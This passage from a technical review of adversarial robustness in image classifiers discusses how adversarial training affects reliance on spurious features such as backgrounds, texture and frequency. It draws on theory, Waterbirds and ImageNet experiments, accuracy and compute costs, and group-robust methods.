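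A pattern this rare is spurious but hardly useful. If it appears in three of 60,000 images, all from a class that makes up a tenth of the data, its correlation with that class is only about 0.02. An attack that perturbs images along it would not fit either of the usual accounts well. The attack would not exploit a real feature of the task, because the pattern predicts almost nothing about new images. But networks trained on the same images could all learn the pattern, so the attack might transfer between them and appear to exploit a feature of the data.

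Yang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about some adversarial examples and noted evidence that it cannot explain all of them. The relabelling experiments are one reason for doubt, because a new network could not have learned to classify thousands of ordinary test images from patterns that occur in only a few training images.

### Birds on the wrong background

The most direct test on photographs applies the relabelling experiment to datasets whose spurious feature is known. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) made a random-target dataset from Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird only in the training set, and trained a new network on it. They did the same with SpuCoAnimals, where big dogs mostly appear outdoors and small dogs indoors.

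Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the combination of animal and background that it classifies least accurately. In Waterbirds, that combination is a waterbird on land, which appears in only 56 training images.

| Trained on | Waterbirds, all | Waterbirds, worst group | SpuCoAnimals, all | SpuCoAnimals, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 87.56% | 64.97% | 83.13% | 65.60% |
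| $\ell_2$ PGD images, target labels | 86.08% | 56.58% | 78.10% | 56.06% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD images, target labels | 86.02% | 61.72% | 79.43% | 57.53% |

The perturbations must also have carried information about the birds themselves, because the new network scored about 86% overall on the Waterbirds test images and 57% to 62% on the worst group. If the perturbations had contained only background patterns, the network would have learned to classify backgrounds and been right on about half of the test images and almost none of the worst group.

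The features that attacks exploit seem to carry somewhat more information about the background than ordinary training images do. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 8.4 points lower than with standard training, while overall accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. On SpuCoAnimals, worst-group accuracy dropped by 9.5 points and overall accuracy by 5.0. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy dropped by only 3.3 points, which is close to the variation between runs.

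This experiment measures what networks learn from the perturbations, which isn't quite the same as how far the perturbations point along each feature. All the networks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. It could probably already recognise birds and backgrounds, so a faint signal in the perturbations might have been enough for the networks to connect birds and backgrounds with the labels. Random targets also let robust features leak in, and a large background is a robust feature. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the non-robust part is spurious.

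Sadiku and colleagues also tried a different kind of perturbation, which changes few pixels and must keep the image plausible as a member of the target class. A network trained on these relabelled images reached 76.05% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, 11 points higher than with standard training, but its overall accuracy was about a point lower. The networks that supplied the gradients had learned from the same photographs, so the share of spurious features in a perturbation depends partly on the constraints on the search.

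## What does adversarial training remove, and at what cost?

Adversarial training uses no information about which features are spurious. It penalises a feature according to how far an attack can move it. For a linear classifier, the best attack lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by the same amount for every input, so the inner half of the min-max problem has an exact solution:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(y\,w^\top (x+\delta)\big) = L\big(y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\big)$$

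Here $L$ is the loss as a function of the margin, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm from Goh's formula. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each unit of weight lowers the worst-case margin by $\varepsilon$, whichever feature it is on.

In the example of 1,000 weak features, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the average margin, so standard training uses all of them. Under adversarial training with shifts of 0.2, the attack can subtract 0.2 from the margin for each unit of weight. This is more than a weak feature adds, so training drops the weak features. It keeps the strong feature, which adds 0.9. Clean accuracy falls by about five points, and the classifier is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

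If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.03, the weak features would still be worth using. The averaging classifier would be right 98.7% of the time under attack, so dropping the weak features would make it less robust as well as less accurate.

### A prior on features

In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, an $\ell_2$ attack has a gentler effect. Standard training estimates the class means $\pm\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, and robust training does the same on attacked inputs. Their Theorem 2 covers budgets up to some limit. It shows that robust training still learns the true means, but replaces the covariance with

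$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

With no attack, $\lambda$ is infinite and $\Sigma_r$ equals $\Sigma$. As the attack budget grows, $\lambda$ falls and the identity matrix $I$ makes up more of $\Sigma_r$.

In the earlier example with means $\pm(1,1)$ and variances 4 and 1, setting $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to attacks with a typical length of about 0.74. The attacks push inputs away from their class means, proportionally more in the narrow direction, so the model learns variances of 5.83 and 2.62. The classifier's weights change from 0.25 and 1 to 0.17 and 0.38, which gives the narrow direction about twice the weight of the wide one instead of four times. Clean accuracy falls slightly, from 86.8% to 86.0%, and accuracy under an attack of that length rises from about 67% to 68%.

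Robust training in this model makes the classifier rely less on narrow directions, but it never reduces the weight on a predictive direction to zero. If the variance is equal in every direction, the classifier doesn't change. Training against the $\ell_\infty$ attack on the weak features, however, can push small weights to zero, because the penalty is a sum of absolute weights.

Theorem 3 shows that robust training reduces the largest possible angle between the classifier's gradient and the difference between the class means. With the variances above, this maximum falls from 37° to 22°. For the means in the example, the angle falls from 31° to 21°.

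Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is best understood as a prior on features, an assumption that people build in before the network learns from the data. The assumption is that small pixel changes shouldn't affect the answer. The norm determines which features the prior disfavours, and the budget determines how strongly.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that standard training on filtered data can produce a robust network. The filtered data consisted of CIFAR-10 training images rebuilt to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these images had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When the images were rebuilt from a standard network's features instead, the new network had almost no robustness. Removing features from the data is therefore enough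 to make a network more robust, but adversarial training might work differently inside a network.

### Cleaning a feature instead of deleting it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training mostly removes a small, fragile part from each of many otherwise good features, rather than deleting fragile features or learning new robust ones.

Their theory covers two-layer networks and inputs of the form $x = Mz + \xi$. The columns of $M$ are $d$ perpendicular patterns, $z$ gives the strength of each pattern, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ patterns are present in any one input, and the label is the sign of $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$. After standard training, many of the hidden units have weights of roughly this form:

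$$w_i \approx \underbrace{M_j}_{\text{one pattern}} + \underbrace{\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'}\,M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

The first part detects a single pattern and is robust. The second is a faint mixture of all the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, with one hidden unit for each, and every input contains 27 of the patterns at a strength of about 0.19. Ignoring constants and thresholds, the mixture changes a unit's response to an ordinary input by only about 0.003, because few of its terms are active and those mostly cancel. An attack of length 0.14 along the mixture gives all 10,000 terms the same sign and shifts each unit by about 0.04. These shifts add up to about 1 over the 27 active units, which is enough to cancel a typical score. If each unit contained only its own pattern, the same attack would shift the score by just 0.04.

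The mixture builds up because gradient descent moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns, with signs that match the label, is one such direction. Later training on ordinary inputs does little to remove the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The patterns are perpendicular, so overlap between features, as in superposition, is not the cause either. The attack direction is the same for every random seed, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

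They then proved that adversarial training makes the network robust even though the squared length of the change in its weights is a vanishingly small fraction of the weights' total squared length. A purified network can be as accurate as the original because both nearly minimise the ordinary training loss.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 partly supported the purification theory. Most units in a ResNet-34 kept similar weights when adversarial training followed standard training, and the attacks afterwards looked less like noise and more like real images. But some similarity in weights is likely whatever the mechanism, because adversarial training started from the standard network's weights. Clean accuracy was above 80% for the standard networks and above 65% for the adversarially trained ones, so purification may reduce clean accuracy in practice, a loss the theory doesn't include.

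### Robust features that overtake fragile ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied a different kind of data, in which each image is divided into patches and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. The robust feature, like a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches, while the non-robust feature, like the texture of the cat's fur, is faint but appears in many.

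In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. At the start of training, each feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths, because the activation function is cubic for small inputs. The non-robust feature grows faster because its sum is 15, while the robust feature's is 8. Once the network can classify the training images using the non-robust feature, the loss is small, so the robust feature grows little. They proved that standard training produces a network that is accurate but vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when the robust feature is strong enough and the non-robust one is widespread enough.

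Adversarial training also begins with the network learning the non-robust feature. In the simulation, the network reached perfect clean accuracy while its robust accuracy was still zero. But as the network relies more on this feature, the attack becomes better at erasing it. With a budget of 1.2, an attack can completely remove a feature of strength 1 but cannot reduce a feature of strength 2 below 0.8. Training on the attacked images then stops increasing the weights on the non-robust feature, while the weights on the robust one keep growing. In the simulation, this change came after about 150 of 1,000 training steps.

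Removing a fragile feature's influence entirely would lower accuracy if that feature carried information the others lacked. In Li and Li's model, the network instead keeps what it learned about the fragile feature early on, but the robust feature eventually outweighs it. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, because every image contains both features and either is enough to identify the class. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the same units keep detecting the same patterns, and only the faint mixtures disappear.

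Li and Li tested their account on real images by rebuilding handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to contain mainly the features of a standard network (the non-robust versions) or an adversarially trained one (the robust versions). They then tracked how well other networks classified these images during training. Standard training mostly improved accuracy on the non-robust versions, while adversarial training improved it on the robust ones. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, since we would expect a network to do well on images built from the features of a similarly trained network.

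Both theories suggest that standard training could learn some of the features needed before adversarial training begins. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that starting with a period of standard training reduced total training computation by 8% to 25%. Clean accuracy improved, and robustness was similar or better. Some of the reduction is automatic because the first period needs no attacks, but the results suggest that features from standard training are a useful starting point.

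### Gradients that people can interpret

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people than those of standard networks. Many researchers took this as a sign that robust networks see more as people do. One possible explanation, from Theorem 3, is that adversarial training turns the gradient towards the difference between the classes. Another, from feature purification, is that it removes noise-like mixtures from the gradient.

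Later experiments partly support this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks fooled their most robust network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. On 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An attack on a robust network can therefore add something that people recognise as the wrong class, even with a budget of 8/255.

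But attacks that work on people don't show that people and networks have the same boundary between two classes. To test whether they do, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures that one adversarially trained network confidently labelled as, say, a lion and another as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

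Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. This gap is partly due to the test's design. The two networks disagreed about every image, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. The networks' similar scores do show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

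A better comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since these images were designed to be difficult for robust networks. Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people usually sided with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to human judgments in some ways, but a large difference remains.

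### The price in accuracy, data and compute

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much clean accuracy 186 models lose on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The gap in the last column is an average over the models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of a standard model with exactly the same architecture.

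| Benchmark and budget | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

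The averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, so they don't describe the best current methods. They may also understate how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, because about a quarter of the robust models for the $\ell_\infty$ version of CIFAR-10 had extra training data, which can raise clean accuracy too. The most robust model was less accurate than the best standard model of any architecture, by 5.9 points on that benchmark and 12.2 points on ImageNet.

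Recent methods modestly reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5% without reducing its robustness. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 89.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network and 50,000 synthetic images, about three points more than an earlier method under the same conditions. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 36.2%, well below the best in the table.

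The attacks also make training slow. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the usual ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as a standard one. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacked only the quarter of each batch closest to the decision boundary, which roughly halved the attack computation. On CIFAR-10, this gave 79.3% clean accuracy and 40.3% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, both slightly higher than when attacking every image. Standard training in the same experiment gave 89.3% and 11.6%.

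The highest scores need far more data than the benchmarks provide. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on hundreds of millions of synthetic ones, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. The group fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

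### When the data force a trade-off

Whether any classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on how close the classes are. If an attacker can make images from two classes identical, no classifier can label both correctly under attack. The attacker can move each image by at most $\varepsilon$, so the two must start no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If images of different classes are always farther apart than that, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest possible unperturbed image is perfectly accurate with or without an attack.

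In the model with 1,000 weak features, there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy because attacked examples look like rare examples of the opposite class. For the data of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Li and Li, a robust and equally accurate network exists, at least with high probability, but standard training ends at a fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues described a similar case, so a data-based account of adversarial examples doesn't require a trade-off.

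Li and Li point to evidence that typical perturbation budgets are much smaller than the distances between images of different classes in real datasets. This suggests that ordinary photographs are mostly of the second kind, although images of different classes outside those datasets could be closer together.

A robust classifier can also exist that a simple model cannot represent. Allen-Zhu and Li give an example in which a linear classifier labels every clean input correctly, but no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can do much better than guessing under attack. A two-layer network can learn to be robust on the same data because it can ignore signals below a threshold. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from networks that are too small or have too little data.

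Progress on CIFAR-10 supports this. At the same perturbation budget, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison beats the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues by about 6 points in clean accuracy and 29 in robust accuracy, even though it was tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the PGD used in 2017. If the data had made the original loss of clean accuracy unavoidable, later models could not have improved on both measures. Removing adversarial bugs should not reduce accuracy either, since the bugs carry no information about the class.

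The attack budget probably does limit robust accuracy to some extent. The three people tested would have averaged about 90% on the full set if they had correctly classified every attacked image that the network of Bartoldson and colleagues got right. That is close to the predicted ceiling for networks. They are a small sample from one research team, but their mistakes show that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change what a small image appears to depict. Keeping the original label on such an image lowers a network's clean accuracy only if similar images also occur naturally in the other class.

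## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

Adversarial training can push a network towards a spurious feature as well as away from one, because it penalises reliance on fragile features, whether or not they are spurious.

Suppose a core feature is always +0.4 for one class and −0.4 for the other. A spurious feature is +2 or −2, and its sign matches the class 90% of the time. A linear classifier can label every example correctly by using the core feature. Early in standard training, it relies more on the spurious feature, which is larger, but with long enough training it will use the core feature to label every example correctly.

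An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.5 can push the core feature from 0.4 to −0.1. Each unit of weight on this feature therefore lowers the worst-case margin by 0.1, so adversarial training gives it no weight. The attack can only reduce the spurious feature from 2 to 1.5, which doesn't change its sign. The adversarially trained classifier uses only the spurious feature and is 90% accurate with or without an attack. In a new setting where the spurious feature matches the class only half the time, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the classifier that uses the core feature is still 100% accurate without an attack.

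Part of the damage comes from the loss function. A classifier that weights the core feature ten times as heavily as the spurious feature labels every clean example correctly in both settings, and is as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained classifier. Adversarial training doesn't find this classifier because the loss falls as margins on attacked inputs grow, and any weight on the core feature shrinks those margins.

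If the two features swap sizes, the attack can reverse the spurious feature but not the core one, so adversarial training makes the model stop using the spurious feature, as advocates of the method hope.

### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues gave the first clear account of this problem in 2022. In earlier work with other co-authors, Moayeri and Feizi noticed that a few adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to core features, but did not explain why.

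Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. The number depends only on the core features, and the spurious features are correlated with those. If the model has weights $\theta$ and a mean squared error of $\sigma_\theta^2$ on clean inputs, its average loss under the worst attack is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

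where $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm again. With no attack, the best weights are zero on every spurious feature. An attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and the model may be able to reduce that penalty by spreading its weight over more features.

Goh's formula for fragility shows how this works with just two features. Let the core feature always equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the spurious feature equal it 95% of the time. The table gives the correlation with the label that remains after an attack of size 0.5:

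| Attack norm | Core feature alone | Average of the two | Spurious feature alone, if three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker has to divide the budget between the core and spurious features, so a model that uses both is harder to attack. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so adding a spurious feature of the same size as the core one doesn't help. But if the spurious feature is much larger, the same budget distorts it less, and relying on it helps against attacks under all three norms.

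Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved for the best weights in a model with two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with the attack budget, and for large $\ell_1$ budgets it levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the model used spurious features only when they were scaled up, and used them more as the scale or the budget increased. Models that used spurious features had a higher loss than core-only models once the correlations changed.

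The theorem gives only the loss, and the results about spurious features come from these numerical examples. The theory also puts core and spurious features in separate parts of the input, whereas in a photograph they can overlap. Because the standard model uses no spurious features, the theory can't describe a case in which adversarial training reduces reliance on them.

### Tests on photographs

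To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with networks from standard training. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, one of each for each of five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

One test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers cut out the main object and paste it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background. This drop was larger than in the standard network for nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations and five of the ten trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. For a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

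In the Waterbirds test, the group kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. They then measured how much accuracy dropped when birds appeared against the other background instead of their usual one. The drop was larger than the standard network's for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

The evidence is therefore strong for $\ell_2$ training. For $\ell_\infty$ training, five or six out of ten is about what we would expect with no effect, although the gaps tended to grow with the budget. On a wider version of ResNet-50, some $\ell_\infty$ networks had smaller gaps than the standard network, which the group could not explain.

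In a third test, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured which lowered accuracy more. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000 classes, only $\ell_2$ training did. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes than between ten broad ones, so an attack needs a smaller change to make one class's background resemble another's. This fits their theory, but they didn't measure the size of the features directly.

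They also compared two kinds of change to the test images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions, which leave the link between objects and backgrounds intact. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in line with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell by more. They attribute the extra loss to spurious features, though some of it could come from ObjectNet's changes in viewpoint, which alter the visible shape of the object.

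Lower clean accuracy complicates all these comparisons. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% drop gets 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 75.8% for the standard network. A network that is worse at recognising objects might rely more on backgrounds regardless of how it was trained. A standard network with equally low accuracy would be a useful control.

### Spurious features can raise robust accuracy

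Moayeri and colleagues also tested the link in reverse by adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness. They made most images from five of the CIFAR-10 classes slightly redder and most images from the other five slightly greener. They then trained ResNet-18 networks in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same colour pattern.

Accuracy under attack was higher when the colours were more reliable. Colour also raised clean accuracy, but the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack. This was because an attacker could not remove the tint, so it still indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to. The tint changed a whole colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels, while a common attack budget is 8 levels.

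Brightness worked the same way, and so did real backgrounds when the group trained and tested ImageNet-9 networks on images whose backgrounds matched the class. In nearly every case, the backgrounds raised accuracy under attack more than they raised clean accuracy.

Benchmarks that measure robust accuracy on images from the same source as the training data can give a network a higher score for relying on a large spurious feature.

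### What later work has added

The strongest recent qualification concerns $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a linear classifier on clean data with one core feature and one spurious feature. They perturbed the data to fool this classifier, trained a second one on the perturbed data, and tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

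Both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier less accurate when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes better than the core feature. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations helped when the correlation was moderate, or when the core feature separated the classes better. The $\ell_2$ perturbations gave no consistent benefit.

The first example shows why a moderate correlation matters. A feature of size $s$ that matches the label with probability $q$ adds $(2q-1)s$ to the average margin per unit of weight, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack removes $\varepsilon$. With $s = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, this leaves $1.6 - 0.5 = 1.1$. With $q = 0.6$, it leaves $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so adversarial training drops the feature despite its size.

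Wang and colleagues state their condition in terms of how easily each feature separates the classes. In their examples every feature has the same amount of noise, so the feature that separates the classes better is also the larger one. We therefore can't tell from the results whether what matters is how easily a feature separates the classes or how large it is relative to the perturbation budget. Their main calculations used a very small budget of 0.01, and they tested only synthetic data, though the same patterns appeared when they ran ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at each step.

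*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* adds evidence from photographs, using a variant called inverse adversarial training. This method also computes small changes that make the network more confident in the right class, and uses the network's outputs on the changed images as training targets. On a subset of ImageNet, these changes shifted the network's attention from the object to the background, more so than with ordinary adversarial training. Attention maps show only roughly what a network uses, but the result agrees with the earlier tests.

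The same work suggests that relying on backgrounds is not always bad. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from 50 images in each ImageNet class, accuracy fell for many classes but hardly changed or even rose for others. They therefore trained a network to reduce the influence of the background only where it seemed to mislead. A background that helps on ImageNet could still mislead elsewhere.

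### Less reliance on texture

Adversarial training reduces reliance on some features, and texture is the best-documented case. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, restyled test images to look like paintings, which changes local texture but mostly preserves shape. They also included a control that the background tests lacked: a standard network, deliberately undertrained so that its clean accuracy was similar to that of some adversarially trained networks.

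| Training | Restyled Caltech-256 | Restyled Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.83% | 7.25% |
| Standard, undertrained | 9.75% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, nine versions | 19.75–22.53% | 15.07–21.05% |

The percentages count only images that each network had classified correctly before restyling. All the adversarially trained networks did better than both standard ones, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The adversarially trained networks still failed on more than three-quarters of the restyled images.

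A network that relies less on texture doesn't necessarily rely more on whole shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that individual units in robust networks mostly detect simple, low-level features, without a strong preference for either shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the common view that standard networks favour texture in the first place.

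Texture is also not always spurious, since it predicts the class of a real animal but may be useless in a drawing of one. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) found that networks can recognise some ImageNet classes from about 5% of the frequencies in an image, mostly ones that carry texture. Relying on these frequencies could help on new test sets that kept the textures, but hurt on sketches and other artistic versions.

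In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Networks that relied less on texture did not generally do better in new settings, which suggests that texture is not the main cause of failure there. They measured preference for shape with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Networks that preferred shape were less accurate on ordinary images, and accuracy under attack was unrelated to accuracy on most other tests. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that used shape and texture about equally did best on sketches and other artistic images.

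### Why fog is harder than noise

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies give the broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies give the fine detail. In photographs, most of the variation is at low frequencies, so a small perturbation can overwhelm the fine detail but hardly affects the broad patterns. A network trained against such perturbations therefore learns to ignore fine detail.

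Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images and counting the errors. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Corruptions that mainly affect fine detail should therefore hurt it less, and broad changes such as fog should hurt it more. The group's results, averaged over five levels of severity, mostly agree:

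| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Contrast changes | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Adversarial training fails most clearly on fog, where the adversarially trained network lost about 15 points from its clean accuracy and the standard network lost about 6. The evidence on contrast is less clear. The adversarially trained network scored lower on those images because its clean accuracy was lower, but it lost about 10 points, compared with about 14 for the standard network. However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also reports that adversarially trained networks are less robust to changes in contrast on ImageNet.

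Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the training should have helped. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, because these carry less of the information in a photograph, but can't ignore low ones.

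Like the medical image results, these tests measure resistance to damage. They don't measure what happens when the link between a feature and the class changes, and success at one need not carry over to the other. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) describes a form of adversarial training tuned for corrupted images. On three other kinds of altered images, this training changed accuracy by only +1.1, +0.4 and −0.1 points.

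### Which feature breaks first

Most of these results fit the view that adversarial training reduces reliance on a spurious feature if that feature is more fragile than the core features under the chosen norm and budget, and increases it if the core features are more fragile. Texture is fragile, so adversarially trained networks rely on it less. A lake behind a bird is harder to alter, so if the attack can erase the fine markings that identify the bird, training pushes the network toward using the lake. By the same reasoning, adversarial training should reduce reliance on a scanner's faint noise pattern, but not on a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray.

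For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the condition must also account for how fragile the features are in combination. Even when the core and spurious features are equally fragile, as in the table of norms, the model will add the spurious one because the combination is harder to attack than the core feature alone. This may be why $\ell_2$ training increased reliance on backgrounds more consistently than $\ell_\infty$ training did.

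The attack budget can also change which features the model learns to rely on. In the first example, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 leaves the core feature at 0.3 or more, and after long adversarial training the model still relies on it. With a budget above 0.4, the model stops relying on it. Predicting this for a real network would require knowing which of its features are core and how far an attack can move each one, and researchers rarely know either.

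### Methods that target spurious features directly

Another approach is to tell the training process which feature is spurious. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training data into groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y) \mid g\big]$$

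This is another min-max problem, but the worst case is over groups $g$ instead of small perturbations. A classifier that relies on the background will have a high loss on waterbirds on land, so it has to learn other features.

A simpler method gives each group equal weight. In the first example, the spurious feature would then match the label only half the time, so it would not help predict the label. Combining this with adversarial training would still fail at a budget of 0.5, because the attack erases the core feature. Without the spurious correlation, no classifier could then do better than guessing under attack.

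Both methods need a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one network, then training another that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. Many of these come from the rare groups. It still uses group labels on a smaller validation set to choose its settings. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists these results for Waterbirds:

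| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% |
| Equal weighting of groups | Training and validation | 87.6% |
| JTT | Validation only | 86.7% |

Some methods use no group labels and try to discover the groups from the data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares methods from all three categories.

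Reweighting also needs examples that break the correlation. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. This version has no rare group to upweight, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the task is to recognise birds or backgrounds.

A related form of adversarial training lets the attacker change only the spurious feature, by any amount. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) defines robust error as the average loss after replacing the spurious feature with its worst possible value. A model that uses only core features has the same error with or without this attack. According to the same paper, removing a spurious feature can still reduce accuracy. The attack also requires someone to identify the spurious feature and find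 a way to change it without changing the core features.

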